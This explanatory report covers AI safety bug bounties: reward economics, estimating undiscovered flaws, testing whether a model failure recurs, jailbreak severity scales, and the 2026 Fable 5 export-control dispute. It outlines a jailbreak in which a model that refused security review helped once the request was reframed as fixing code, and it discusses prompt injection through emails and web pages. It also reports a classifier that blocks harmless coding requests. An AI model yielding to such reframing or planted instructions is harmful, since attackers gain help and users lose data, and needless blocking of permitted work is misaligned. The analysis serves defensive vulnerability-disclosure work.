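Organisers can also make a search more attractive by reducing the work involved. If better tools, a helpful explanation of the system or practice questions cut the work from 200 hours to 100, the $35,000 prize would be worth $35 an hour. That is a bigger improvement than raising the prize to $50,000, and it might well cost less. Payments for partial success also help, because they reduce the risk of earning nothing. In its later contests, Anthropic instead moved money from partial to universal jailbreaks. This makes sense if it mainly wants to know whether a universal jailbreak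 exists, but it increases the risk that participants will earn nothing.

A bounty looks cheap to the company because unsuccessful participants do most of the work without being paid. A hired tester with the same skill, charging $100 an hour, would cost the company an average of $200,000 per success, compared with a single prize of $35,000. But the company would also learn about every failed attempt, and that information may be worth much of the difference when it needs evidence that a safeguard is strong.

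### Why new searchers find more

People who keep testing the same system eventually run out of ideas. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied rewards from 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one programme.

They described this with power laws, in which one quantity changes as a fixed power of another. The chance that a researcher finds *k* bugs in a programme falls roughly as *k* to the power −1.85, while the total reward rises as *k* to the power 1.40. The expected payoff is the product of the two, so it falls as *k* to the power −0.45. By the tenth bug it is about 35% of what it was at the first, so a sensible researcher will often move to another programme.

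The crowd as a whole did not show the same decline. The number of bugs found in a programme rose as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers would find about 2.14 times as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues explain that each researcher brings a different combination of skills and habits, and so tests the software in ways that others haven't. They advise companies to spend money on recruiting new people instead of trying harder to keep those who have already done well.

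Bug discoveries also slowed over time. On average, the rate was proportional to the time since launch raised to the power −0.4, so a year-old programme would be finding bugs at about a fifth of its first-week rate. Researchers left for newer programmes. Maillart and colleagues recommend drawing attention to major updates, when there is new code to examine, and perhaps raising rewards temporarily. An AI company could do the same when it releases a new model or gives an agent a new tool.

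Recruiting probably helps less than the figure of 1.10 suggests. A large product with many bugs attracts many researchers, so the number of bugs may partly explain the number of researchers. The data also came from rewards, so they seem to leave out people who searched and found nothing. A company that doubled its list of participants would recruit many such people, and their reports would still need review.

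Finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more serious ones. The number of people Microsoft rewarded rose by 63% in a year, from 344 to 562, but its total payout rose by only about 18%, so the average per person fell from $49,000 to about $35,000. eSecurity Planet links this to AI tools, which let more people take part but may mainly find simpler flaws.

A vetted programme should keep changing its membership. If a group finds nothing new in a year, the safeguards may be strong, or the group may have run out of ideas. A cheap way to find out which is to invite a few people with different backgrounds, such as a chemist who has never attacked a model or a tester who works in another language.

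### Estimating what nobody has found

A company that uses two teams can estimate how many flaws both have missed. Ecologists do something similar when they mark some of the fish in a lake, release them and count the marked fish in the next catch.

Suppose that one team finds 20 flaws in an AI agent and another finds 15, with 5 in common. The second team has found 5 of the first team's 20, or a quarter. If it finds a quarter of all flaws, whether or not the first team knows about them, its own 15 must be a quarter of the total. The estimated total is therefore 60:

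20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

Between them the teams have found 30 different flaws, because 20 plus 15 counts the shared ones twice. About 30 remain unfound.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. The first assumption fails if both teams use the same AI tool, because it will tend to lead them to the same flaws. Suppose this raises the overlap from 5 to 10. The teams have then found 25 different flaws, fewer than before, but the estimated total falls to 30. Only five flaws appear to remain, when the agent may still have 60 in total, which would leave 35 to find.

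Flaws that the shared tool can't recognise distort the estimate most, because neither team will ever report them. The second assumption also distorts the estimate, because some failures are so obvious that everybody finds them. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, even when the teams use different methods. The estimate can be too high if the teams deliberately divide the work, since they will then find few of the same flaws.

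The estimate is also unstable because the numbers are small. With three flaws in common instead of five, it would be 100, and with eight it would be about 38. So a company shouldn't announce that its agent has 30 undiscovered flaws. It can reasonably treat a high estimate as a reason to keep searching, but it should be suspicious of a low one until it has tried a team with different people and tools.

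Curl's maintainers found that people running the same AI tools often send in the same report. A second subscription to a tool that a company already uses is therefore likely to produce much the same list of flaws. The company would get more from spending the money on a team that uses another developer's model, or on people who work mainly by hand, even if they find fewer flaws in total.

### Repair and the Glasswing backlog

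Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give companies and researchers access to its Mythos model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of these flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the company's figures for 2 November.

| Status | Number |
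|---|---|
| All findings, including unreviewed ones | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Of those listed: reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Of those listed: not yet reported | 193 |
| Of those listed: duplicates | 1,654 |
| Of those listed: withdrawn | 419 |
| Of those listed: fixed | 217 |

Only about 0.6% of all findings are listed as fixed. Reviewers were the first resource to run short. On 8 October, Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, and that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

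Anthropic responded by passing some of this work to maintainers. It sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything at once, and started the scanning service that later mislabelled many ordinary bugs in curl as vulnerabilities. This gets reports out of the company's queue, but it doesn't give the maintainers more time. Some of them had already asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

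Between 8 September and 2 November, the total number of findings rose by 11,813 while the number of fixes rose by 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). At 15 fixes every eight weeks, maintainers would need about fifty years to deal with the 4,866 flaws already reported to them.

The ledger probably undercounts fixes. VulnCheck, a security company that has repeatedly criticised the project, counted 442 entries in public vulnerability catalogues that credit Anthropic, more than twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Projects often publish such an entry when they release a fix, so the ledger may well be out of date. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Anthropic has reported that one release from the security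 company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Companies with large engineering teams can evidently make good use of automated search. But even if the open-source projects were fixing flaws ten times as fast as the ledger suggests, clearing the backlog would take about five years, and new findings would keep arriving.

Delay wastes some of the money already spent on searching. VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. Duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in those eight weeks. Other researchers using similar tools may also have contributed to the rise, and Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so many of the duplicates may be older than they look. Whatever the cause, someone spent money finding and reviewing flaws that others already knew about.

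AI companies control their own models, so they don't have to persuade a volunteer to fix a failure, and one new classifier may stop hundreds of related jailbreaks. It would therefore make more sense for them to count the kinds of failure in their backlog than the individual reports.

### When to move the money

Suppose a company's programme receives 100 reports a month, of which 20 describe serious flaws. Its reviewers can check 60 reports, confirming about 12 of the serious flaws, and its engineers can repair eight. If the company doubled the search, it would still repair only eight flaws a month. With more engineers, it could repair 12. To repair more than that, it would also need more reviewers. More searching would lead to more repairs only once the company was repairing all 20.

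The company should check its review and repair queues before it sets the search budget. If confirmed serious flaws are past their repair deadline, it should move money from search to engineering and retesting. If new reports are waiting too long for a first review, it should move money to triage. Maillart and colleagues suggest that a programme might also temporarily lower its rewards when its staff are overloaded.

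When both queues are under control, the company should spend any spare money on the search method that has recently found the most new serious flaws relative to its full cost, including review. If the latest reports are mostly duplicates, the company should pay for different people or tools before paying for more hours of the same search.

A company has to continue some searching even when repairs are late, because an undiscovered flaw may be worse than any already waiting for repair. If the search finds such a flaw, engineers should repair it first. If they can't do so quickly, the company can switch off the affected feature until it is repaired.

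## How a report is checked and its seriousness decided

Before a company repairs a reported failure, its staff have to reproduce it and decide how serious it is. They can usually reproduce an ordinary software bug by following the reporter's steps once, but a model failure may not recur even when they follow the steps exactly. Whether it does depends on how closely the test matches the original conditions and how many times they try.

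### Repeating a failure

The reviewer needs the exact text that the reporter typed, and any web page, email or file that an agent read before it failed. The model's name isn't enough to identify what produced the answer. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which comes in several families and versions and can run with or without extended thinking. Products that use it, such as Cursor, may also add their own hidden instructions, filters and tools, so a failure in one product may never occur in another. Developers also want to know where the user was, because local laws differ.

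Reporters can be wrong about which model answered them. When its safeguards block a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic now sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. Someone who misses the notice could report an answer from Opus as Fable's.

A chatbot that refuses a request in a new chat may agree to it after forty messages, and some products carry memories from one chat into the next. A reporter should therefore send the whole conversation, including the parts that seem irrelevant, along with any custom instructions. For an agent, the reviewer also needs to know which tools and permissions it had and whether it had to ask before acting. People who use a model through an API should also report its temperature, an adjustable setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words.

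A developer can recover much of this from its logs if it still has them. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly so that it can study jailbreaks. If a report arrives more than 30 days after the failure, the reviewer may have only what the reporter saved.

Finally, the reporter should say how many times they tried, including failed attempts. "The agent forwarded my email" could describe one success in one attempt or one in two hundred.

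### How many attempts are enough

Suppose that a failure has probability *p* of occurring on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it never occurs in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the reviewer sees it at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| True failure rate | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
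| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A reviewer who tries ten times will miss a 1% failure about 90% of the time.

If the failure doesn't occur in *n* attempts, the reviewer can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. This follows from the same formula, because (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to *e* to the power −*pn* when *p* is small, and *e* to the power −3 is about 5%. After 300 attempts without a failure, the rate is probably below 1%. After only three, the exact upper limit is 63%, so the reviewer can't rule out a failure that happens more than half the time.

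A reviewer who writes "could not reproduce" should therefore add the number of attempts. If the company made 300 attempts, the reporter has good reason to look for a mistake in their own account, but if it made only three, the reporter can reasonably ask for more attempts.

These calculations hold only for the conditions the reviewer tested. Suppose an agent follows planted instructions only when the mailbox contains thousands of messages. A reviewer with a nearly empty test account could run the attack 3,000 times and never see it work, even though it would work on many customers' accounts. Reviewers will often learn more from 30 attempts in each of ten set-ups than from 300 attempts in one.

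A program can make the attempts, but a person may have to judge the results. A program can also easily check whether an agent sent an email. But if the complaint is that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a doctor may have to read the answers, and 299 answers at two minutes each would take about ten hours.

### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI's public safety bounty accepts a report of an agent hijacked by someone else's text only if the behaviour is "reproducible at least 50% of the time". OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts it makes or why it chose 50%, and it lists no threshold for the other harmful agent actions the bounty covers.

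The number of attempts makes a large difference to whether an attack passes review. The table shows how often an attack would pass if the reviewer required at least five successes in ten attempts, or at least fifty in a hundred.

| True success rate | Passes with 10 attempts | Passes with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | Almost never |
| 30% | 15% | Almost never |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 70% | 95% | Almost always |

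If a rule requires an attack to work at least half the time and the attack is tested ten times, one that works 30% of the time will pass about 15% of the time. One that works exactly half the time should qualify but will fail 38% of the time. A hundred attempts would almost always reject the 30% attack, but an attack with a success rate close to 50% would still pass or fail largely by luck.

A reporter can also take advantage of small samples. Someone who ran five batches of ten attempts with the attack that works 30% of the time would have a 56% chance of getting at least one passing batch, and could send OpenAI only that one. The reviewer can prevent this by choosing the number of attempts in advance and making them independently of the reporter.

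There is a reasonable case for the rule. It filters out flukes, such as an agent doing something strange once and never again. It also makes reports quick to check. An attack that works at least half the time has about a 97% chance or better of succeeding at least once in five attempts, so a reviewer who sees no success in five can close the report with little risk of wrongly rejecting it. Without a minimum, anyone could claim to have found an attack that works once in a thousand attempts, and the reviewer would need about 3,000 attempts to refute it. The rule also encourages reporters to improve weak attacks before submitting them, which gives engineers clearer examples to work on.

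The success rate alone is a poor guide to how much harm a flaw will do. A failure with a probability of 1% will happen about 10,000 times if users encounter the conditions for it a million times. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If an instruction hidden in an email works on 2% of attempts, an attacker who sends fifty such emails to the same person has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, provided the attempts are independent and nobody notices.

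A company would do better to multiply a flaw's failure rate by the number of times people will be exposed to the flaw and by the harm each failure does. The figures for these three flaws are invented.

| Flaw | Failure rate | Exposures | Loss per failure | Expected loss | Meets the 50% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure web page makes an agent leak an address | 60% | 500 | $20 | $6,000 | Yes |
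| Popular web page does the same | 1% | 1,000,000 | $20 | $200,000 | No |
| Agent pays a forged invoice | 0.1% | 100,000 | $5,000 | $500,000 | No |

The 50% rule would accept only the least harmful of the three.

Even rough estimates are useful. If a reviewer sees three failures in 300 attempts, the true rate probably lies between about 0.2% and 3%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that the popular web page deserves attention before the obscure one.

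The harder problem is that only the company knows how many people use a feature, and some harms have no sensible price. The company could ask reporters for the number of attempts and successes and a description of the harm, then estimate the exposure itself. It would still need a minimum standard of evidence. It could keep the 50% rule as a fast route for reports that a reviewer can check in a few minutes, and accept less frequent failures if the reporter supplies complete records of enough attempts. This would keep most of the time the rule saves reviewers without excluding rare but serious failures.

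### Existing severity scales

The software industry rates the severity of vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each one a score from 0 to 10. According to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, hardware and software vendors developed it because people wanted a uniform rating method. The score depends on how an attacker can reach the system, what access they need, whether a user has to do something first, and how much the attack damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. The vendor usually sets the base score, and organisations that use the software can adjust it to their own circumstances.

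CVSS can score a hijacked agent fairly well. If the agent forwards somebody's email to a stranger after the user opens a particular page, CVSS can record this as an ordinary loss of confidentiality through an attack that requires user action. But it has only coarse categories for attacks that depend on chance, so it would barely distinguish an attack that works on one attempt in ten from one that works on one in a thousand. It also fits failures without an attacker poorly. A chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose may do serious harm without exposing any data or damaging any system.

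Microsoft has published separate severity classes for AI vulnerabilities, covering attacks that manipulate a model's output, tamper with the model itself or extract private information from it. These classes are more useful than CVSS for classifying an AI flaw, but they are still meant for security problems.

Jailbreaks need a different kind of scale because the damage depends on what the answers are worth to an attacker. Anthropic's bounty for biological jailbreaks grades them by how many questions the model answers and in how much detail. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for generative AI, uses a formula, which it gives in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*:

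Score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × danger)

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. The first two are the share of tested vendors and the share of tested models on which the jailbreak works. The others measure how well it works across different subjects and how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that worked on two of five vendors and four of ten models, covered every subject and scored 0.8 for danger would get an overall score of 7.0.

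Because the formula adds the four quantities, a jailbreak can get a high score without being very dangerous. One that worked on every model and every subject but scored only 0.2 for danger would get 7.6. One that worked on only one of ten models from five vendors, but covered every subject and was as dangerous as possible, would get about 6.7. The first would certainly interest more companies, which may be what 0DIN wants to measure. But a government or a developer deciding which jailbreak to stop first should choose the second.

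### The Fable 5 report

In June 2026 a disagreement about the severity of one jailbreak ended with Anthropic withdrawing two models from all their users for more than two weeks. The company had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing and released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block dangerous requests about cybersecurity.

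Anthropic says the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak. According to teiss, a security news site, a person close to the company told reporters that the government had approved the release.

Researchers at Amazon, which also sells access to Anthropic's models, then found a way past some of the safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and the Pentagon's, read their paper at Anthropic's request. She describes it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she founded. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when they asked it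 to fix the code. They then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic imposing export controls on both models. The company needed a licence to give access to anyone outside the United States, or to any foreign national inside it. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it turned the models off for everyone.

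### The government's reasons

Officials gave several explanations for the controls. One told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed it could jailbreak Mythos. The official said the administration had already tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems.

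It matters which model the claim concerned, because Mythos had fewer safeguards by design and went only to selected partners. A jailbreak of Mythos would not have shown that the public could get dangerous help. Moussouris writes that the researchers tested Mythos, Fable and an older model. Anthropic understood the complaint to be about Fable.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had so far provided only verbal evidence. The letter's legal grounds did not clarify the concern. According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but restricted access for foreign nationals in general. It did not identify the military-intelligence uses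 that the models made possible.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. Asked whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member of Congress asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. Other agencies had not reviewed the decision, and Kessler said the procedure did not require them to.

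The government may have had good reasons that it could not publish. Officials could worry about a powerful model whether or not one particular jailbreak was serious, and a safeguard that fails when a prompt is reworded might fail against other rewordings. If those were the reasons, blocking the one technique would remove only a small part of the concern. When Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted him as referring to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risks that they reach someone who isn't supposed to have them. He did not explain in that passage how much the risks had fallen, or why.

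### Anthropic's and Moussouris's assessments

Anthropic concluded that the finding was minor. It ran the same tasks on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models tested could do this too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. An attacker would therefore have gained little by using Fable for these tasks.

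This is good evidence about the tasks in Amazon's report, but Anthropic says only that the other models "could" produce the same demonstration, not how often they did. A model that succeeds once in fifty attempts is less useful to an attacker than one that succeeds every time. The tasks also seem to have been easy. Finding a vulnerability that every model can find doesn't show whether the jailbreak would also let Fable find much harder ones. Anthropic writes that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe a test on code with subtle flaws that only Mythos could find. That test would have addressed the government's concern more directly.

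Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard at all. In her view, they had made a normal request for defensive work, which Fable should fulfil. After repairing a vulnerability, programmers may test the repair with a script that attempts the attack and confirms that it now fails. The same script could work as an attack on an unrepaired system. This probably explains why Anthropic described one of the results as a demonstration of an exploit, while Moussouris described the scripts as tests.

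Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that Moussouris found the jailbreak technique easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. More than a hundred security experts signed a letter asking the government to withdraw the controls, according to Techzine. The letter is better evidence of how much defenders wanted the model than of how serious the jailbreak was, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper.

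| Who judged | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Another company's claim, according to an official; the department's own evaluation, according to Kessler | Serious enough to restrict both models |
| Anthropic | Amazon's report and tests on other models | A minor jailbreak |
| Moussouris | Amazon's paper | Ordinary defensive work, not a bypass |
| CAISI, as reported by Anthropic | Tests of the old and new safeguards | Both sets "extraordinarily strong" |

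If Anthropic reports CAISI's opinion correctly, the Commerce Department's specialists thought highly even of the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had bypassed. Their opinion doesn't necessarily contradict the department's decision, since strong safeguards can have gaps and the specialists may have formed it after 12 June. But it makes the lack of a published assessment harder to excuse.

Each of these judges also had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic was losing sales. Moussouris sells advice on handling vulnerabilities and has long campaigned against export controls that hinder defenders, although she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. The administration was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted. These interests don't show that anyone was wrong, but they are a reason to want an assessment from someone with access to the paper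 and less at stake.

### The new classifier

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier trained to block the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.

The formula for repeated attempts applies to safeguards as well. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic adds that the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also looks for patterns of misuse, which a hundred attempts might well reveal. It doesn't say how many attempts the 99% figure is based on. To be 95% confident of a rate above 99%, it would need at least 299 attempts with no failures, or more if some got through. The figure also covers only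 "the specific technique", so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop someone who reworded the request.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic seems to have been able to block the technique, but she was apparently right about the effect on defenders. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Her next article, published on 2 July, was titled *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

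Anthropic had accepted from the start that its classifiers would block some requests that are probably harmless. It sets them this way so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. It calls this buffer a *safety margin* and made it wider for Fable than for earlier models. On this view, Amazon's researchers had entered the margin without reaching anything the safeguards mainly exist to protect. The idea is sensible, but it makes severity harder for outsiders to judge. They can see that the company failed to block a request it meant to block, but not whether the request was in the margin or beyond it.

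The affair also led to a new HackerOne channel for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable to help with cyberattacks. The channel doesn't pay researchers, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises its terms. Anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, and researchers may send the same jailbreak to other affected companies. They may publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. These terms are much more open than those of Anthropic's paid programme for biological jailbreaks.

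### Scales proposed after Fable 5

Anthropic argued that the industry and governments needed a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In early July it published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had begun to develop with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the scale as explicitly modelled on CVSS. CJS has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

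A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to get a level:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available. A jailbreak that produces expert-level work with severe consequences gets 4, the maximum. One that adds nothing gets 0 and goes straight to CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of attack the same technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability gets 0.
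- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with language models somebody needs to turn the technique into a working attack. A technique that needs many attempts scores lower than one that works immediately.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter has kept confidential gets 0.

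The reviewer may raise the resulting level but may not lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical vulnerability in widely used software, if nobody can fix the problem soon, or if an attacker could combine it with another open finding. This rule helps protect against a company understating the seriousness of an embarrassing report, although the company still chooses the four original scores.

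The first criterion avoids the problem with 0DIN's formula, because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new can't get a high score by working everywhere. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in a widely used logging library that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell first would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects the vulnerability.

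By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding would presumably be CJS-0 or close to it, since every other model that Anthropic tested could do the same work. The US government had restricted both models after learning of a finding that might count as informational on the developer's own scale. A common scale would have made that disagreement obvious within hours but would not have resolved it, because the two sides would still have had to agree whether to score what the researchers had shown or what the technique might do on harder code.

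Measuring each jailbreak against what is already available can also leave a flaw unfixed when several companies share it. Suppose five companies' models will all help with the same attack. Each company could give its own jailbreak a low score because attackers can use the other four models, and none would have much reason to fix the flaw. The reviewer should instead ask what attackers could still do if all five companies fixed it.

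The discoverability score could also penalise careful reporters. If a company used it to set rewards, somebody who kept a jailbreak confidential would earn less than somebody who posted it online. It makes sense to treat a public jailbreak as more urgent, but the company should leave discoverability out when it calculates payments.

CJS covers only help with cyberattacks. Companies could adapt it to biological weapons fairly easily, because capability gain and breadth matter there as well. It would be less suitable for hijacked agents, because the severity of a hijacking depends mostly on how many people use the agent and what it has permission to do. It also has no way to rate the harm a chatbot does to its own user.

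By November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, had proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS and lists capability gain, scope and ease of deployment among its criteria. These closely resemble three of the four criteria in Anthropic's draft. The forum's system is still a proposal. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Anthropic and its partners were also trying to agree on what counts as a universal jailbreak, a term that companies already use to decide who wins their largest prizes.

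The developers could test any such scale before adopting it by giving the same twenty reports to reviewers at several companies, at CAISI and at a university, and having each group score them independently. If the groups usually came within one level of each other, a score would mean much the same thing whoever assigned it. If companies consistently scored jailbreaks of their own models lower than outsiders did, someone else should do the scoring.

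## Which intake controls are justified

Checking reports is expensive, so a company can save money by receiving fewer of them. An *intake control* is any rule that limits who may report, what they may report, how often, or at what cost. Bounties have always had some controls, but organisations added many more in 2026. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* dates the start of the company's surge in AI-written reports to February. Bugcrowd said that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks, not counting legitimate reports from people using traditional methods.

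Nearly every control that stops bad reports also stops some valid ones. A *false rejection* occurs when a control or a reviewer turns away a valid report, and the company may never find out about it.

### The cost test

A control is justified when the review time it saves is worth more than the valid reports it loses. Suppose a company receives 100 reports a week, of which 5 are valid, and each review costs $300. That cost is realistic. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) writes that each report to curl occupied three or four people for thirty minutes to three hours each, which comes to $150 to $1,200 per report at $100 an hour.

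The company is considering a filter that stops 80% of invalid reports and 10% of valid ones. In an average week, it would stop 76 invalid reports and half a valid one. This would save the company 76.5 reviews, worth $22,950, so the filter is worthwhile only if losing a valid report costs the company and its users less than $45,900.

If 40 of the 100 reports were valid, the same filter would stop 48 invalid reports and four valid ones. It would save $15,600, and the break-even cost would fall to $3,900 per lost report. The general formula is:

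Break-even cost = review cost × (1 + (share of invalid reports stopped ÷ share of valid reports stopped) × (invalid reports ÷ valid reports))

The first ratio measures how well the filter separates good reports from bad ones, and is 8 in both examples. The second ratio falls as the share of valid reports rises. Curl's validity rate rose from below 5% in 2025 to about 15% in spring 2026, and at 15% the break-even cost would be $13,900. An unchanged filter that was justified in 2025 could therefore do more harm than good a year later.

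Losing a report usually causes less harm than the flaw could do in total, because the reporter may try another channel or somebody else may find the same flaw. A company could estimate the harm from losing a report by multiplying the flaw's expected harm by the chance that nobody else reports the flaw in time.

Now suppose the company's staff can review only 40 reports a week instead of all 100. If they chose 40 at random, they would read two of the five valid reports on average. With the filter, they would receive an average of 23.5 reports, including 4.5 valid ones, and could read them all.

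| | 5 valid reports in 100 | 40 valid reports in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews saved by the filter | 76.5 | 52 |
| Money saved | $22,950 | $15,600 |
| Valid reports lost | 0.5 | 4 |
| Break-even cost of a lost report | $45,900 | $3,900 |
| Valid reports read, with 40 reviews and no filter | 2 | 16 |
| Valid reports read, with 40 reviews and the filter | 4.5 | 30 |

An overloaded company in effect rejects reports, but without choosing which ones or telling the people who sent them. If it accepts 100 reports a week and reads 40, it can't catch up, because the backlog grows by 60 every week. Apple uses this argument in its bounty guidelines, warning that investigating ineligible reports can delay its response to serious flaws.

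One very harmful failure can change whether a filter is justified. Suppose that losing an ordinary valid report costs $20,000, so the filter easily passes the test when 5 reports in 100 are valid. If one valid report in a thousand describes a failure that would cause $100 million of harm, the average cost of losing a valid report rises by $100,000 and the filter fails the test.

This argument reverses when reviewers are overloaded. Random selection would miss the report of the catastrophic failure 60% of the time, while the filter would stop it only 10% of the time. But the filter might be more likely to stop that report than others. If the report came from an ordinary user, and the filter stopped 75% of reports from ordinary users, the company would do better to choose reports at random.

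### Why people send unchecked reports

Reporters often have little reason to check their findings. Suppose someone finds a possible flaw that has a 5% chance of being real, the reward is $1,000, and checking it would take $50 worth of work. They would earn $50 on average whether they sent it unchecked or checked first and sent it only if it was real, but checking would add $50 of work. Someone who cared only about the money would never check, however little work it took. Yet the check would save the company an average of $285 in review costs.

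Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, in a 2016 paper that Maillart and colleagues cite, attribute unchecked reports to misaligned incentives. Competition makes the problem worse. According to *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), a bounty normally goes only to the first person to send a valid report, so anyone who stops to check may lose the reward to a rival. Apple reduces this pressure by paying for the first *complete* report of a flaw, even if somebody else has already sent an incomplete one.

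A penalty for invalid reports would give people a reason to check their reports before submitting them. In this example, a penalty of about $53 would make the $50 check worthwhile, because a reporter who skipped it would have a 95% chance of paying the penalty. The penalty could be money, reputation or future access. Reputation may be the weakest of these, since *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul et al., 2023) found that bug hunters placed little value on it. Their main complaints were about unresponsive companies and disputes over how their reports were graded. A badly run control could make both problems worse.

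The table lists the most common controls.

| Control | What it stops | Whom it wrongly excludes | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required evidence | Guesses and invented flaws | Users who can't make a failure happen again | Faked logs and recordings |
| Accounts and identity checks | Offenders returning under new names | Anonymous insiders, people without accepted documents | Borrowed identities |
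| Rate limits | Floods from one person | Productive researchers | Extra accounts, several flaws in one report |
| Reputation thresholds | People with a bad record or none | Newcomers, experts from other fields | Easy reports to other programmes |
| Deposits and fees | Reports that the sender expects to fail | Poor researchers, ordinary users | Paying and hoping for a large prize |
| AI screening | Obvious spam and duplicates | People who write badly or describe an unfamiliar failure | Text written to please the screener |
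| Bans | Known offenders | People whose work has improved | New accounts |
| Invitation-only entry | Almost everyone the company doesn't know | People who find a flaw by accident | Asking a member to send the report |
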